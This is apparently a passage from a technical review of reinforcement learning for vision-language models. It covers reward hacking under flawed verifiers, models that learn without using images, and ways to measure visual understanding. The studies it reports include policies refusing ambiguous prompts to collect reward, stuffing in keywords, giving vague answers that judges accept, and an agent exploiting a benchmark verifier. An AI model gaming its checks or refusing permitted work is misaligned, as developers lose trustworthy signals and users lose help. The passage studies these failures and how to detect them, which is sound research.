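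The answer-aware reward gives these decisions less weight and makes answering an ambiguous prompt worth more than refusing it. It also adds up to 3 points for using words from the reference response:

```
keyword score = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear)
```

A response with a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5. This reward function still doesn't use the image. The evidence-aware reward adds a check for visual evidence, and the two versions of this check are described below.

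### Measuring what the reward misses

For the safety questions, Qwen3-VL-235B served as the oracle and played no part in training. It received the image, the request, the risk label and the reference, and judged whether each response was a hack, for instance because it refused when the reference gave a normal answer. In a separate comparison, it scored the responses from before and after reinforcement learning from 0 to 10. Yao and colleagues derive four measures from these judgements:

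```
reward hacking rate = hacks / all responses after RL

newly rewarded failure rate = hacks among responses that earn more
    reward than before RL / all responses that earn more than before RL

reward-oracle gap = average of (oracle score after RL − score before RL)

worse rate = responses with a lower oracle score after RL / all responses
```

Here "before RL" means the model after supervised fine-tuning. The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the oracle's score and, despite its name, doesn't include the training reward. A negative value means responses got worse.

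Take 200 evaluation prompts, with counts invented for illustration:

| Training reward compared with before RL | Responses | Hacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Equal or lower | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The reward hacking rate, the share of all responses that are hacks, is 30%. The newly rewarded failure rate, the share of hacks among responses whose reward increased, is 50%, or 40 of 80 responses. A response is three times as likely to be a hack if its reward increased than if it didn't, so the training reward is favouring the wrong responses. If only 12 of those 80 responses were hacks and the reward hacking rate were still 30%, the newly rewarded failure rate would be 15%, and most hacks would be among responses whose reward hadn't increased.

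In the real experiment, the second rate exceeded the first for the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures rather than just leaving old ones in place. The comparison doesn't quite prove that, because neither rate depends on whether the earlier response to the same prompt was already a hack. In the invented example, 25 of the 40 hacks might have replaced earlier hacks that received lower rewards, leaving only 15 new failures. The oracle scores are better evidence of harm. For the 2B model under the outcome-only reward, the training reward rose steadily while the average oracle score fell by 0.98 points.

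### Better rewards helped more reliably than larger models

The table gives reward hacking rates, in per cent, on the evaluation set without ambiguous prompts. The last column uses the keyword version of the evidence check.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

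Larger models hacked less under every reward, but under the outcome-only reward the rate of hacking barely fell beyond 8B. The evaluation set has 320 prompts, so the difference between the 8B and 32B models is two or three responses.

At 32B, only 18.3% of responses under this reward were hacks, but 54.9% scored lower than before reinforcement learning. The second figure includes any drop in the oracle's score, even one too small or too ordinary to qualify as a hack. The length penalty probably contributed to these drops, since it rewards brief answers regardless of what they leave out. The 54.9% alone doesn't show that the model got worse, because two equally good models will often give different answers, and each will score higher in about half of those cases. However, the average score also fell by 0.64 points, which confirms the decline.

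Under the answer-aware reward, the average score rose slightly at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but between 26.4% and 41.7% of responses scored lower than before. Yao and colleagues interpret these drops as harm to individual responses that doesn't show in the average, but some of them could be ordinary variation between two responses.

The charts gave a similar result. When the reward checked only the format, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Accuracy gained 0.17 for each unit of reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 under answer-aware rewards.

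### Ambiguous prompts

The team then added ambiguous prompts to both the training and the evaluation data. Under the outcome-only reward, the hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4B model. If the 2B model's rate on the clear prompts didn't change, its rate on the ambiguous ones must have been about 58%.

Much of this follows from the design, because the outcome-only reward gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous prompt than for answering it, while the reference response is an answer. The oracle will therefore tend to count the refusal as a hack. The answer-aware reward removes that conflict, yet hacking still rose by 3.3 to 5.1 points across the four sizes. Yao and colleagues attribute the hacking to the reward, not the difficulty of the prompts, but their experiment can't fully separate the two because the evaluation set changed along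 with the training set. It does show that adding borderline cases to training doesn't fix the problem while the reward scores them wrongly.

### Why the keyword check made things worse

To check for visual evidence cheaply, Yao and colleagues had a model list what each training image contains, about 19 entries on average. The evidence-aware reward then compares words:

```
evidence score = 1.5 × √(share of the listed evidence mentioned)

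penalty = 2 × share of content words found in neither the list
    nor the reference
```

The policy can raise the first score by naming listed objects, whether or not they are relevant to the question. Because of the square root, the first few names raise the score most. The penalty applies to some invented objects, but also to correct descriptions that use different words. A response loses nothing for using a listed word in a false statement, because a program that only matches words scores "The man is holding the knife" and "the knife is on the table" much the same.

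In the other version, Qwen3-VL-235B uses the image to rate the response as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded, which adds 1, 0.25 or −1 points to the reward. Refusals skip this judge and score zero, so they can't earn grounding points by listing objects. The judge lowered the hacking rate on the chart questions from 10.0% to 8.5%. Keyword matching had raised the rate on the safety questions from 25.5% to 27.7% at 2B.

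Yao and colleagues changed both the verifier and the task, although they say that they kept the intervention fixed and varied only the verifier. The charts may therefore simply have been a better setting for evidence rewards. The model that judged grounding during chart training was also the oracle, and a policy trained to satisfy a judge tends to do well when the same judge evaluates it. The differences are also small, with the keyword check adding only about 7 to 11 hacks among 320 responses at each of the four sizes. It is plausible that the keyword check does harm, since the effect had the same direction at every size and the formula shows how it could arise, but the benefit of the model judge needs to be tested on the same task with an independent oracle.

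### What the algorithm comparison measured

The team also compared GRPO with two related algorithms. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) modifies GRPO by letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster and by skipping groups in which every response earns the same reward.

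For this comparison, the team used an extreme reward. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, another response containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and anything else lost 1. Long responses lost more.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate at 2B, 4B and 8B |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2%, 48.5%, 45.5% |

Suppose one of eight responses produces the golden sentence and the other seven each lose a point. RLOO gives the golden response an advantage of 6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the advantage to 2.65, and it would still be 2.65 if the sentence earned 500 points. Yao and colleagues reasonably suggest that this smaller advantage slows the collapse.

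However, the policy can't learn any useful behaviour from this reward. All learning moves it towards the template, so the slowest learner looks the most robust. GRPO was the slowest of the three to reach a high reward at 2B. The ranking provides little evidence about which algorithm is safest under a mostly correct reward, where slow learning also delays the intended improvement. The explanation for DAPO is even weaker. The paper attributes DAPO's result to decoupled clipping, which sets separate upper and lower limits on each update, but the listed settings contain a single clip range of 0.2. This evidence is too weak to guide a developer's choice of algorithm, and fixing the reward had a clearer effect.

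### When the oracle is also a model

Yao and colleagues used Qwen models for the policy, the labels, the references and the oracle, without a large-scale human check. Models from one family can miss the same errors. In the comparison that produced the 0-to-10 scores, the prompt also labelled which response came from the baseline and which from the trained model, and presented them in that order. The earlier tests of reward models showed that judges can favour a response because of its position, so a better design would hide the labels and swap the order.

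*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using a task where the environment itself reports success, so measuring success doesn't depend on a model's judgment. It used a vision-language model as a judge to reward an agent for assembling a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task because the judge kept reporting success too early. Reward hacking can therefore occur even when the judge can see the images.

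*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turned written policies into code that can check both a decision and its explanation exactly, then built seven verifiers with known defects. A verifier that scored only the outcome chose between faithful and unfaithful explanations no better than chance, with an error rate of 50.4%. A more lenient check on the explanation was wrong 20.8% of the time. But the outcome-only reward soon reached its maximum, so it mostly stopped providing a training signal after a few steps, while training on the lenient check lowered the true reward in every replication. An error rate measured before training therefore doesn't predict how much damage a verifier will do, because training reinforces the errors that increase the policy's reward.

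Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied text-only policies that answered medical and science questions. A training verifier checked each response against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the maximum dose". Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured how many of them three judges from different companies all rejected. This measure resembles the newly rewarded failure rate, but it compares each checkpoint with the previous one.

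With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of new credit on medical questions that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65%. This share was similar for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the benefit of scale that Yao and colleagues found may depend on the task and the reward. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The two verifiers had differed much less on ordinary responses before training, when GPT-4o-mini agreed with the judges on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

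### Verifier failures in developers' own runs

Flawed verifiers have also disrupted the training of large general-purpose models. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), the technical report on two open vision-language models, describes a training run on several kinds of task. The verifier for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but those for two groups of general image questions were not. In one group, the policy adjusted its wording to raise the reward without becoming more accurate. In the other, which had several images per question, it found shortcuts that repeatedly got past the verifier. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing, and scores on three science and mathematics benchmarks fell sharply.

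The science verifier hadn't changed. All the tasks train the same parameters, so a bad reward for one can damage the others. The report attributes the collapse to the multi-image verifier, but the run had two weak verifiers and doesn't separate their effects.

In a pilot run with a poorly designed verifier, the policy trained for more than 500 iterations before it learned to give vague answers. When asked to count objects, it replied "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some model judges accepted. For a question about relativity, it answered that the velocity was very close to the speed of light.

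Rule-based rewards can also be hacked. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) credits them with effectively mitigating reward hacking, and describes using model judges where no rule applies. That is reasonable when the rule measures what the developer wants. In *VLM-R1* (2025), the reward for object detection was mean average precision, a standard measure of how well predicted boxes match the true ones. The policy learned to predict far too many boxes, and its benchmark results got worse. Adding a term that discouraged excess boxes largely stopped this.

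*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports that an agent learned to exploit the benchmark's verifier when it was used as a reward. The agent inserted increasingly complex code into its tool calls, and the verifier accepted them. Adding a general check on style fixed the problem.

A model can also be unable to refuse when it should. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GRPO to make a model forget particular concepts, rewarding it for using broader terms instead. On a dataset of faces, the model had no way to abstain and hallucinated severely, naming a person, withdrawing the name and looking at the image again. Supervised fine-tuning on suitable refusals reduced this, so removing refusals altogether is a poor way to fix over-refusal.

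### Remedies tested at scale

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate reward on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The method divides the desired response into criteria and checks each one with a program where possible. For example, if a response should state the time on a clock, a language model extracts the stated time and a program compares it with the correct time. The extractor doesn't receive the correct time, so it can't copy it. The same language model, given a different prompt, judges the remaining criteria against a written reference.

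This judge doesn't receive the image. Yu and colleagues argue that a judge with the image might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never stated it. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of error in text. In 35% of the undeserved credits they classified, the verifier treated something unstated as if the response had said it. Both studies give reasons against Yao and colleagues' recommendation to use a judge that sees the image. The choice depends on what the reference contains, because a text-only judge can compare a response with a detailed reference but can't confirm a true visual detail that the reference omits.

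Failing any essential criterion sets the whole reward to zero, so the policy can't make up for a wrong answer by meeting easier criteria. Compared with ordinary verifiable rewards, the method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three training sets. Yu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method on those same benchmarks, which inflates both sets of scores. Their separate audits found fewer false positives on failed responses, which is more direct evidence that the reward was harder to exploit.

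The GLM developers used a simpler method, with a separate verifier for each type of task. A verifier should treat "43" and "43.0" as the same answer in mathematics, but as different answers when a model transcribes text from an image. They also recommend unit tests, which are small cases with known results. *Gaia2* builds such tests by altering correct actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verifier's verdict. Any exploit found during training can become a new test.

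It is less clear whether penalizing drift from the starting model reduces hacking. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using a penalty with a coefficient of 0.00001 to limit hacking on prompts scored by a reward model, and no penalty on prompts with verifiable answers. The GLM developers removed the penalty because it held back the model's abilities, and Yu and colleagues also trained without it. Yao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04 in their GRPO runs and still found high hacking rates. None of these reports compares hacking with and without the penalty under the same reward.

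A stronger verifier can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's responses had become more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise.

### What to log and when to stop

The developer should set aside several hundred prompts before the run, covering every task and including benign prompts that look risky. At regular intervals, such as every 25 steps, the current policy answers them. The log should then contain:

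- The training reward and an independent score for the same responses, separately for each task. A known answer or measured success is the best independent score. Otherwise, use judges from different model families and have people check a sample.
- The reward hacking rate, the newly rewarded failure rate, and the hacking rate of the model before reinforcement learning, which shows how many failures are new.
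- The refusal rate on benign prompts, the share of near-identical responses, and response length. For detection tasks, also record the number of boxes.
- The drift from the starting model, and the share of groups in which every response earns the same reward. The Seed1.5-VL developers reduced their use of prompts on which reward and drift rose quickly together, which they took as a sign of easy prompts. The same pattern could come from a newly found shortcut, so it is worth reading those responses.

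An automatic measure can only detect the failures that its designer anticipated, so someone should also read the responses whose reward rose most since the last checkpoint, where a new exploit will usually appear first.

The training verifier's own outputs can't replace an independent score. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a model called PERCEVAL to find hallucinated words and lower the credit for those words alone, rather than penalize the whole response. The share of responses that PERCEVAL flagged fell at first and then levelled off, which the paper presents as evidence against hacking. But the share would also level off if the policy had learned to write hallucinations that PERCEVAL misses.

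Training reward is just as poor a guide to when to stop training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with the weak verifier, its performance on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain, but the training reward was still at or near its highest value.

The same study offers a signal that requires fewer resources and no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer calculates how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. As training succeeds, the difference shrinks because the policy responds without the rubric more as it would with it. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the judges' score. The team identified the peaks after the runs had finished, and nobody has yet shown that the signal works for responses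 about images.

A workable rule is to pause when the independent score on any important task falls clearly below its best value at two checks in a row while the training reward holds steady or rises. How large a drop counts as clear depends on the number of prompts. With 300 prompts and a hacking rate near 30%, sampling error is about 5 points either way, so a 2-point change doesn't justify a pause. A sudden jump in refusals of benign prompts or in identical responses justifies pausing at once. After pausing, the developer should return to the best earlier checkpoint, repair the verifier and rescore the saved responses before continuing. In a run that mixes tasks, this applies even when only one task has failed, since the GLM run got worse at science because of verifiers unrelated to science.

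## Making the model use the image during training

After training, a policy can answer more questions correctly and satisfy an independent judge, yet have learned little from the training images. This happens because a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct observation, as in the banana example. The answers do improve, so this isn't reward hacking in the sense of the last section.

### How a policy learns without seeing

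GRPO can learn from any group in which some responses succeed and others fail. If each response is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of N responses contains both kinds is

```
1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N
```

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The model solved 9.7% of the problems when every diagram was blank. The team sampled five responses per problem. If all the problems were equally easy to guess, about 40% of these groups of five would contain both right and wrong answers. The real share is lower because some problems are easier to guess than others, but it is still enough for the model to learn from.

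Training on a correct response can teach the policy something useful even when the problem's diagram is blank. The policy might invent a plausible triangle, apply the right theorem to it and get the right number. Training then makes that reasoning more likely, and the policy can use it later when the diagram is visible.

### Training on blank and mismatched images

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,100 Geometry3K problems in four setups. One used the original problems. The others replaced every diagram with a blank image, replaced each diagram with a random image from the dataset, or kept the diagrams but deleted the conditions and the question from the text. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with the gain over the starting model in brackets. All these tests used intact images and text.

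| Training data | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Normal problems | 44.74 (+5.02) | 53.52 (+2.63) |
| Blank images | 42.25 (+2.53) | 53.15 (+2.26) |
| Random images | 42.45 (+2.73) | 54.23 (+3.34) |
| Text removed | 42.34 (+2.62) | 53.51 (+2.62) |

At 3B, each kind of damaged data produced about half the normal gain. At 7B, blank images produced 86% of the normal gain, and random images did slightly better than the correct ones. Random images led by only 0.7 points, and the scores have no error ranges, so it is safer to call it a tie. The condition without text is hard to interpret because geometry diagrams often show the lengths and mark the unknown side, so the image alone gives the policy a complete problem.

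The pattern also held for other training sets. With CLEVR, which asks about rendered scenes of simple shapes, the 7B model averaged 51.9% after normal training and 52.4% after training on blank images. Blank images contain no shapes, so the model trained on them must have learned something other than how to interpret such scenes.

Both trained models still need the image at test time. When the team also blanked the test images, the normally trained 7B model fell from 53.5% to 30.7%, and the model trained on blanks fell from 53.2% to 31.5%. Blind training seems to have improved what the models do with information they could already extract. Results from MathVerse, a benchmark that moves information between the text and the diagram, fit this explanation. Normal training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on the versions with the most text, but by only 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two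 versions that depend most on the diagram.

A re-test with three random seeds found a somewhat larger benefit from real images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K and tested it on held-out problems from the same set. Training on uniform gray images recovered 52% of the normal gain. For the 7B model the share was 78%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%, so the real diagrams contributed something at both sizes. Gray images still recovered about half the gain on the 497 questions where the starting model already gave a readable answer, which suggests that blind training did more than teach the model to put its answer where the checking program looks for it.

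Accuracy on geometry can rise while a visual skill gets worse. Ye and colleagues asked models for the coordinates of a named point in pairs of plots that differ in one fact. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both plots right. They trained the 3B model, including its vision encoder, for 400 steps on real images. In two runs, geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy on the pairs fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. However, the 7B model gained 3.5 points on the same pairs in a shorter run with real images.

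### When a video model stops following the order of events

A model's dependence on the input can also fall within a few training steps. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos with an ordinary reward for correct answers. At intervals, the model answered 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events, once with the video frames in order and once with the same frames shuffled. Until about step 16, between 75% and 78% of its answers were the same both times. Between steps 16 and 24, the share rose to about 91% and then levelled off. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same curve.

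Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that don't change when the frames are shuffled:

```
reward = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh
```

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct, f is 1 if the format is right, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and the policy gives the same answer for the shuffled video. Each is otherwise 0. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives percentages of questions after the runs levelled off. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction from the rates Xu reports.

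| λ | Answer unchanged | Accuracy | Correct and changed | Wrong and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 14 | 19 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 17 | 35 |

With λ = 1, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 89% before falling to 67%. Xu also tested when to add the penalty by resuming the unpenalized run from three checkpoints and training each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The share fell to 60% when the penalty started before the jump, ended between 74% and 78% when it started during the jump, and ended between 78% and 88% when it started afterwards.

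The measurements don't fully support Xu's conclusions that the model stops using the video, that the penalty makes it use the video again, and that the penalty works best early. Shuffling changes the order of the frames but removes none, so a model that gives the same answer both times may still be using the video. For example, one frame of a boy throwing a ball may be enough to answer what he does after picking it up. About three quarters of the answers were already unchanged at the start, which suggests that many of the questions didn't require the frame order, or that the model had never used it. The jump could partly reflect a better ability to answer from single frames. Testing the model without the video would separate these explanations.

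The penalty also pays the policy for changing a right answer. With λ = 1 and the correct format, the rewards are:

- Correct, and different for the shuffled video: 1
- Correct, and the same for the shuffled video: 0
- Wrong: 0.1

When a question's answer doesn't depend on order, a faithful policy earns less reward than one that answers wrongly. The policy can also collect the full reward by recognizing a shuffled video and choosing any other option for it. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of answers that changed rose by 43 points, but correct answers accounted for only 13 of those points. Xu interprets the fall in accuracy as the loss of an inflated part of the score, but the reward could equally have pushed the policy away from correct answers.

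The advice to intervene early is plausible but weakly supported. The three resumed runs began from different levels, so comparing their final levels exaggerates the advantage of starting early. The level fell by roughly 16 points in the run that started before the jump and by 3 to 13 points in the one that started after it. When the penalty applied from the first step, the shortcut still formed and receded only later in training. As Xu acknowledges, all of this evidence comes from one model and one penalty design.

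### Three changes to the training objective

Several methods keep the answer reward and make the objective depend on the image as well. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (PAPO; Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rewards a policy whose probabilities change when most of the image is hidden. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards image descriptions that are sufficient to answer the question. *Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both a masked image and a noisy one in a method called differential visual reasoning policy (DVRP).

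The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with each method to the same model trained with similar reinforcement learning on the same data, but without the method. The benchmarks differ, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Average accuracy without and with it | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | 58.8% → 61.7% | 42% more time per step |
| Vision-SR1 | 50.7% → 52.2% | 24% more training time |
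| DVRP | 65.4% → 69.7% | Two more image conditions to process for each response |

### Comparing the original image with a masked one

Before designing PAPO, Wang, Guo and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from a 3B model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. In many cases the model reasoned well but misread the figure, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

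PAPO adds these steps to each GRPO update:

1. Sample responses with the original image, as usual.
2. Black out a random 60% of the image's patches.
3. Compute how probable the same responses are with the masked image.
4. Raise the objective when the two probabilities differ.

With r for the probability under the original image divided by the probability under the masked one, the full objective is

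```
GRPO objective + γ × (r − log r − 1)
    − η × (entropy with original image + entropy with masked image)
```

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens, and γ and η are weights. A token whose probability is 0.6 given the image and 0.2 given the masked image has r = 3 and contributes 0.90. A word such as "therefore", which is about equally likely in both cases, contributes almost nothing. The method needs no labels or second model.

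The policy can exploit this term because it has no upper limit. A token with r = 100 contributes 94.4, whether or not it helps answer the question. When the weight was too large, the policy began to generate irrelevant text whose probabilities differed greatly between the two images. At 3B, doubling γ from 0.02 to 0.04 reduced average accuracy from 49.9% to 34.4%. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02 unless the team added the entropy terms, which discourage such erratic output. Blacking out the whole image sped up the collapse and worked less well, since it rewards the policy for reacting to any picture, regardless of content. The warning signs were rising entropy, falling reward and a growing share of tokens that hit the limit on update size.

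PAPO's headline gains need some correction. Wang, Guo and colleagues report an improvement of up to 17.5%, but that figure compares PAPO with a collapsed run of DAPO (the GRPO variant described earlier). An entropy penalty alone raised DAPO's average from 55.0% to 62.3%, compared with 63.2% for PAPO. In the comparison with GRPO at 7B, one counting benchmark accounts for about 60% of the total gain. Ordinary GRPO also rose to 61.3%, close to PAPO's 61.7%, when the team removed its penalty for drifting from the starting model.

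The case for PAPO is stronger at 3B. With the drift penalty removed from both methods, PAPO scored 53.2% and GRPO scored 50.2%. PAPO also corrected 41% of 60 errors that the team had traced to misreading the image. At that size it adds only 19% to the training time per step, so it is reasonable to try first, provided the developer starts with a small γ and monitors the entropy.

PAPO applies its extra term to every token, although few tokens depend on the image. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) compared the model's predictions on Geometry3K with and without the diagram and found that 3.2% of the reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total difference. Later methods therefore work token by token. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses each token's dependence on the image to decide how much credit that token gets. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) rewards correct responses in which the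 model attends to the image most at the tokens that change when the image is masked.

A large change in the policy's output when the image is masked doesn't prove that the policy read the image correctly. According to *PRPO* (2026), many of the tokens that are highly sensitive to masking are just as sensitive to unstable pixel-level features. A policy can therefore satisfy a masking objective by becoming oversensitive to such features, much as it could satisfy Xu's penalty by changing its answers.

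### Rewarding a description that is enough to answer

Vision-SR1 trains the model to describe the image in writing, then reason, then answer. The model earns one reward if the answer is correct. In a second pass, the same model receives only the question and its description. If it gets the right answer again, it earns a visual reward. The algorithm computes separate advantages for the two passes and gives them equal weight in the update.

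If a question requires adding the values of two bars in a chart, a description that includes both values can succeed in the second pass, but "a bar chart of sales by region" fails. A developer can also read the description to see what the model missed, which isn't possible with the probabilities in PAPO.

The second pass checks whether a description is sufficient but doesn't verify that it is true. In the banana example, a policy that ignored the image could write "the banana is yellow" and receive both rewards. It could also include its guess at the final answer in the description.

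Li, Yu and colleagues measured shortcuts as the share of questions where the model answered correctly but its description was insufficient, judged by whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from the description alone. With the visual reward, the reported average fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model. For the 7B model, however, the plain average of the seven benchmark rates is 8.7% with and without the visual reward, and the rate rose on three benchmarks and fell on three. The measure uses the same criterion as the reward, so it should have improved more clearly if shortcuts had become much rarer.

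The accuracy gains are more consistent. Vision-SR1 scored 1.7 points higher at 3B and 1.5 points higher at 7B than models trained on the same 47,000 examples with a reward for the answer only. The gain was 3.5 points on MiMo-VL-7B, which comes from a different model family, though one benchmark of number estimation accounted for nearly half of it. Training for 20 steps took about 13 hours instead of 10.5. The method is better suited to tasks where a short description can contain the necessary information, such as reading values from a chart, than to tasks that depend on texture or exact shape, which words may not preserve.

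### Adding a noisy copy of the image

DVRP addresses the fragility that a masking objective can encourage. For each response, the algorithm computes the policy's probabilities with the original image, a masked copy, and a copy with added noise that leaves the content recognizable. The objective is

```
GRPO objective + λ1 × KL(original, masked)
    − λ2 × KL(original, noisy)
    − λ3 × (entropy with noisy image + entropy with masked image)
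```

KL is the same measure of difference used in the drift penalty. The policy's output should change a lot when the evidence is removed from the image and very little when the image is only made noisy. A policy whose output changes with every disturbance is rewarded on the masked copy but penalized on the noisy one.

Gao and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using ten mathematical and medical benchmarks. Masking alone raised the average from 65.4% to 68.1%, noise alone raised it to 67.0%, and both together raised it to 69.7%. PAPO scored 67.2% in their runs. Masking alone closely resembles PAPO, so the 0.9-point gap between them is a rough estimate of the effect of implementation and tuning. The full method's 2.5-point lead over PAPO is larger, but it comes from a single comparison by the method's developers, so it is unclear how much of it would hold in other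 tests.

The right amount of masking depends on the images. For mathematics, the team hid 60% of each image and used strong noise. For medical images, they hid 20% and used weaker noise, because a small lesion can easily disappear. A developer has to tune the method for each kind of image, and the noisy copy should make each update slower than PAPO's. The extra tuning and computing time are easiest to justify where image quality varies in use, as it does with medical scans.

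DVRP's motivation is less well supported than its results. Gao and colleagues report that removing the image barely hurt a GRPO policy and raised a DAPO policy's score on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, by 3.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that their GRPO-trained 7B model fell from 70.0% to 33.4% on MathVista when they blanked the images. These results conflict if Gao and colleagues removed the images only at test time, but agree if they removed them during training.

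### Questions that can't be answered blind

A developer can also change the questions and leave the objective alone. Ye and colleagues wrote a program that draws plots with labelled points and asks, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The question never names the point, so the policy has to find it. Each plot has a second version. In one pair, the lowest point moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1) while the question stays the same, so a policy that ignores the plot can't get both right. In other pairs, a different point becomes the lowest, or the plot changes in a way that doesn't affect the answer.

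Before training, the team checked the questions by sampling 16 responses to each with the image and 16 without it. Without the image, 0.3% of responses were correct. For 92.9% of the questions, the image helped and the model gave both right and wrong answers, a mix that GRPO needs in order to learn.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with standard GRPO and a reward for the answer and its format. On plots with 20 points, more than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. When they instead trained on gray images for 30 steps, the model gained almost nothing on real plots in any of four runs. This control is direct evidence that the policy learned the skill from the images, which an accuracy gain from PAPO, Vision-SR1 or DVRP can't provide by itself. But adding a caption that contained the answer to the training question reduced the gain by nearly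 two thirds, even with the images still present.

The skill carried over to question types that the model hadn't trained on and to separately built tasks about locating points. But plots are an easy case, because a program has access to every fact in them and can change one at a time. Training on photographs and medical scans requires edited images or carefully matched pairs, and an editing tool can leave traces that reveal the answer.

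Developers can test any question that has a known answer with and without the image, then replace the questions that the model answers correctly without it. The gray-image control requires a second training run, but a short run is enough to start with, since the two conditions already differed after 30 steps here.

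## Measuring whether training improved visual understanding

Suppose a vision-language model scores 60% on a benchmark before reinforcement learning and 70% afterwards. The model may now get more information out of the images. It may also guess better from the wording of the questions, reason better about details it could already extract, or just write its answers in a format the scoring program can parse. Accuracy would be the same in each case, so the evaluator needs other measurements. The easiest to collect is blind accuracy, the share of image questions the model answers correctly without the image.

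### How much models can answer without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured the blind accuracy of four commercial models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used six benchmarks, which cover university exams (MMMU-Pro), videos (Video-MMMU and Video-MME), radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and medical exams (MedXpertQA-MM). Each model received every question with and without its images. The prompt was the same both times, and nothing in it mentioned that the images were missing. The team then calculated a mirage score for each model and benchmark:

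```
mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%
```

Each model's average score across the six benchmarks was between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages across the four models varied more, from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. The paper also gives the number of blind successes for three of the models on three benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy without images, accuracy with images (both in per cent) and the mirage score, in that order.

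| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9, 76.0 (63%) | 49.6, 68.0 (73%) | 44.6, 81.0 (55%) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9, 65.5 (67%) | 49.2, 65.9 (75%) | 37.9, 77.8 (49%) |
| MicroVQA | 43.8, 61.5 (71%) | 44.9, 63.5 (71%) | 32.1, 68.8 (47%) |

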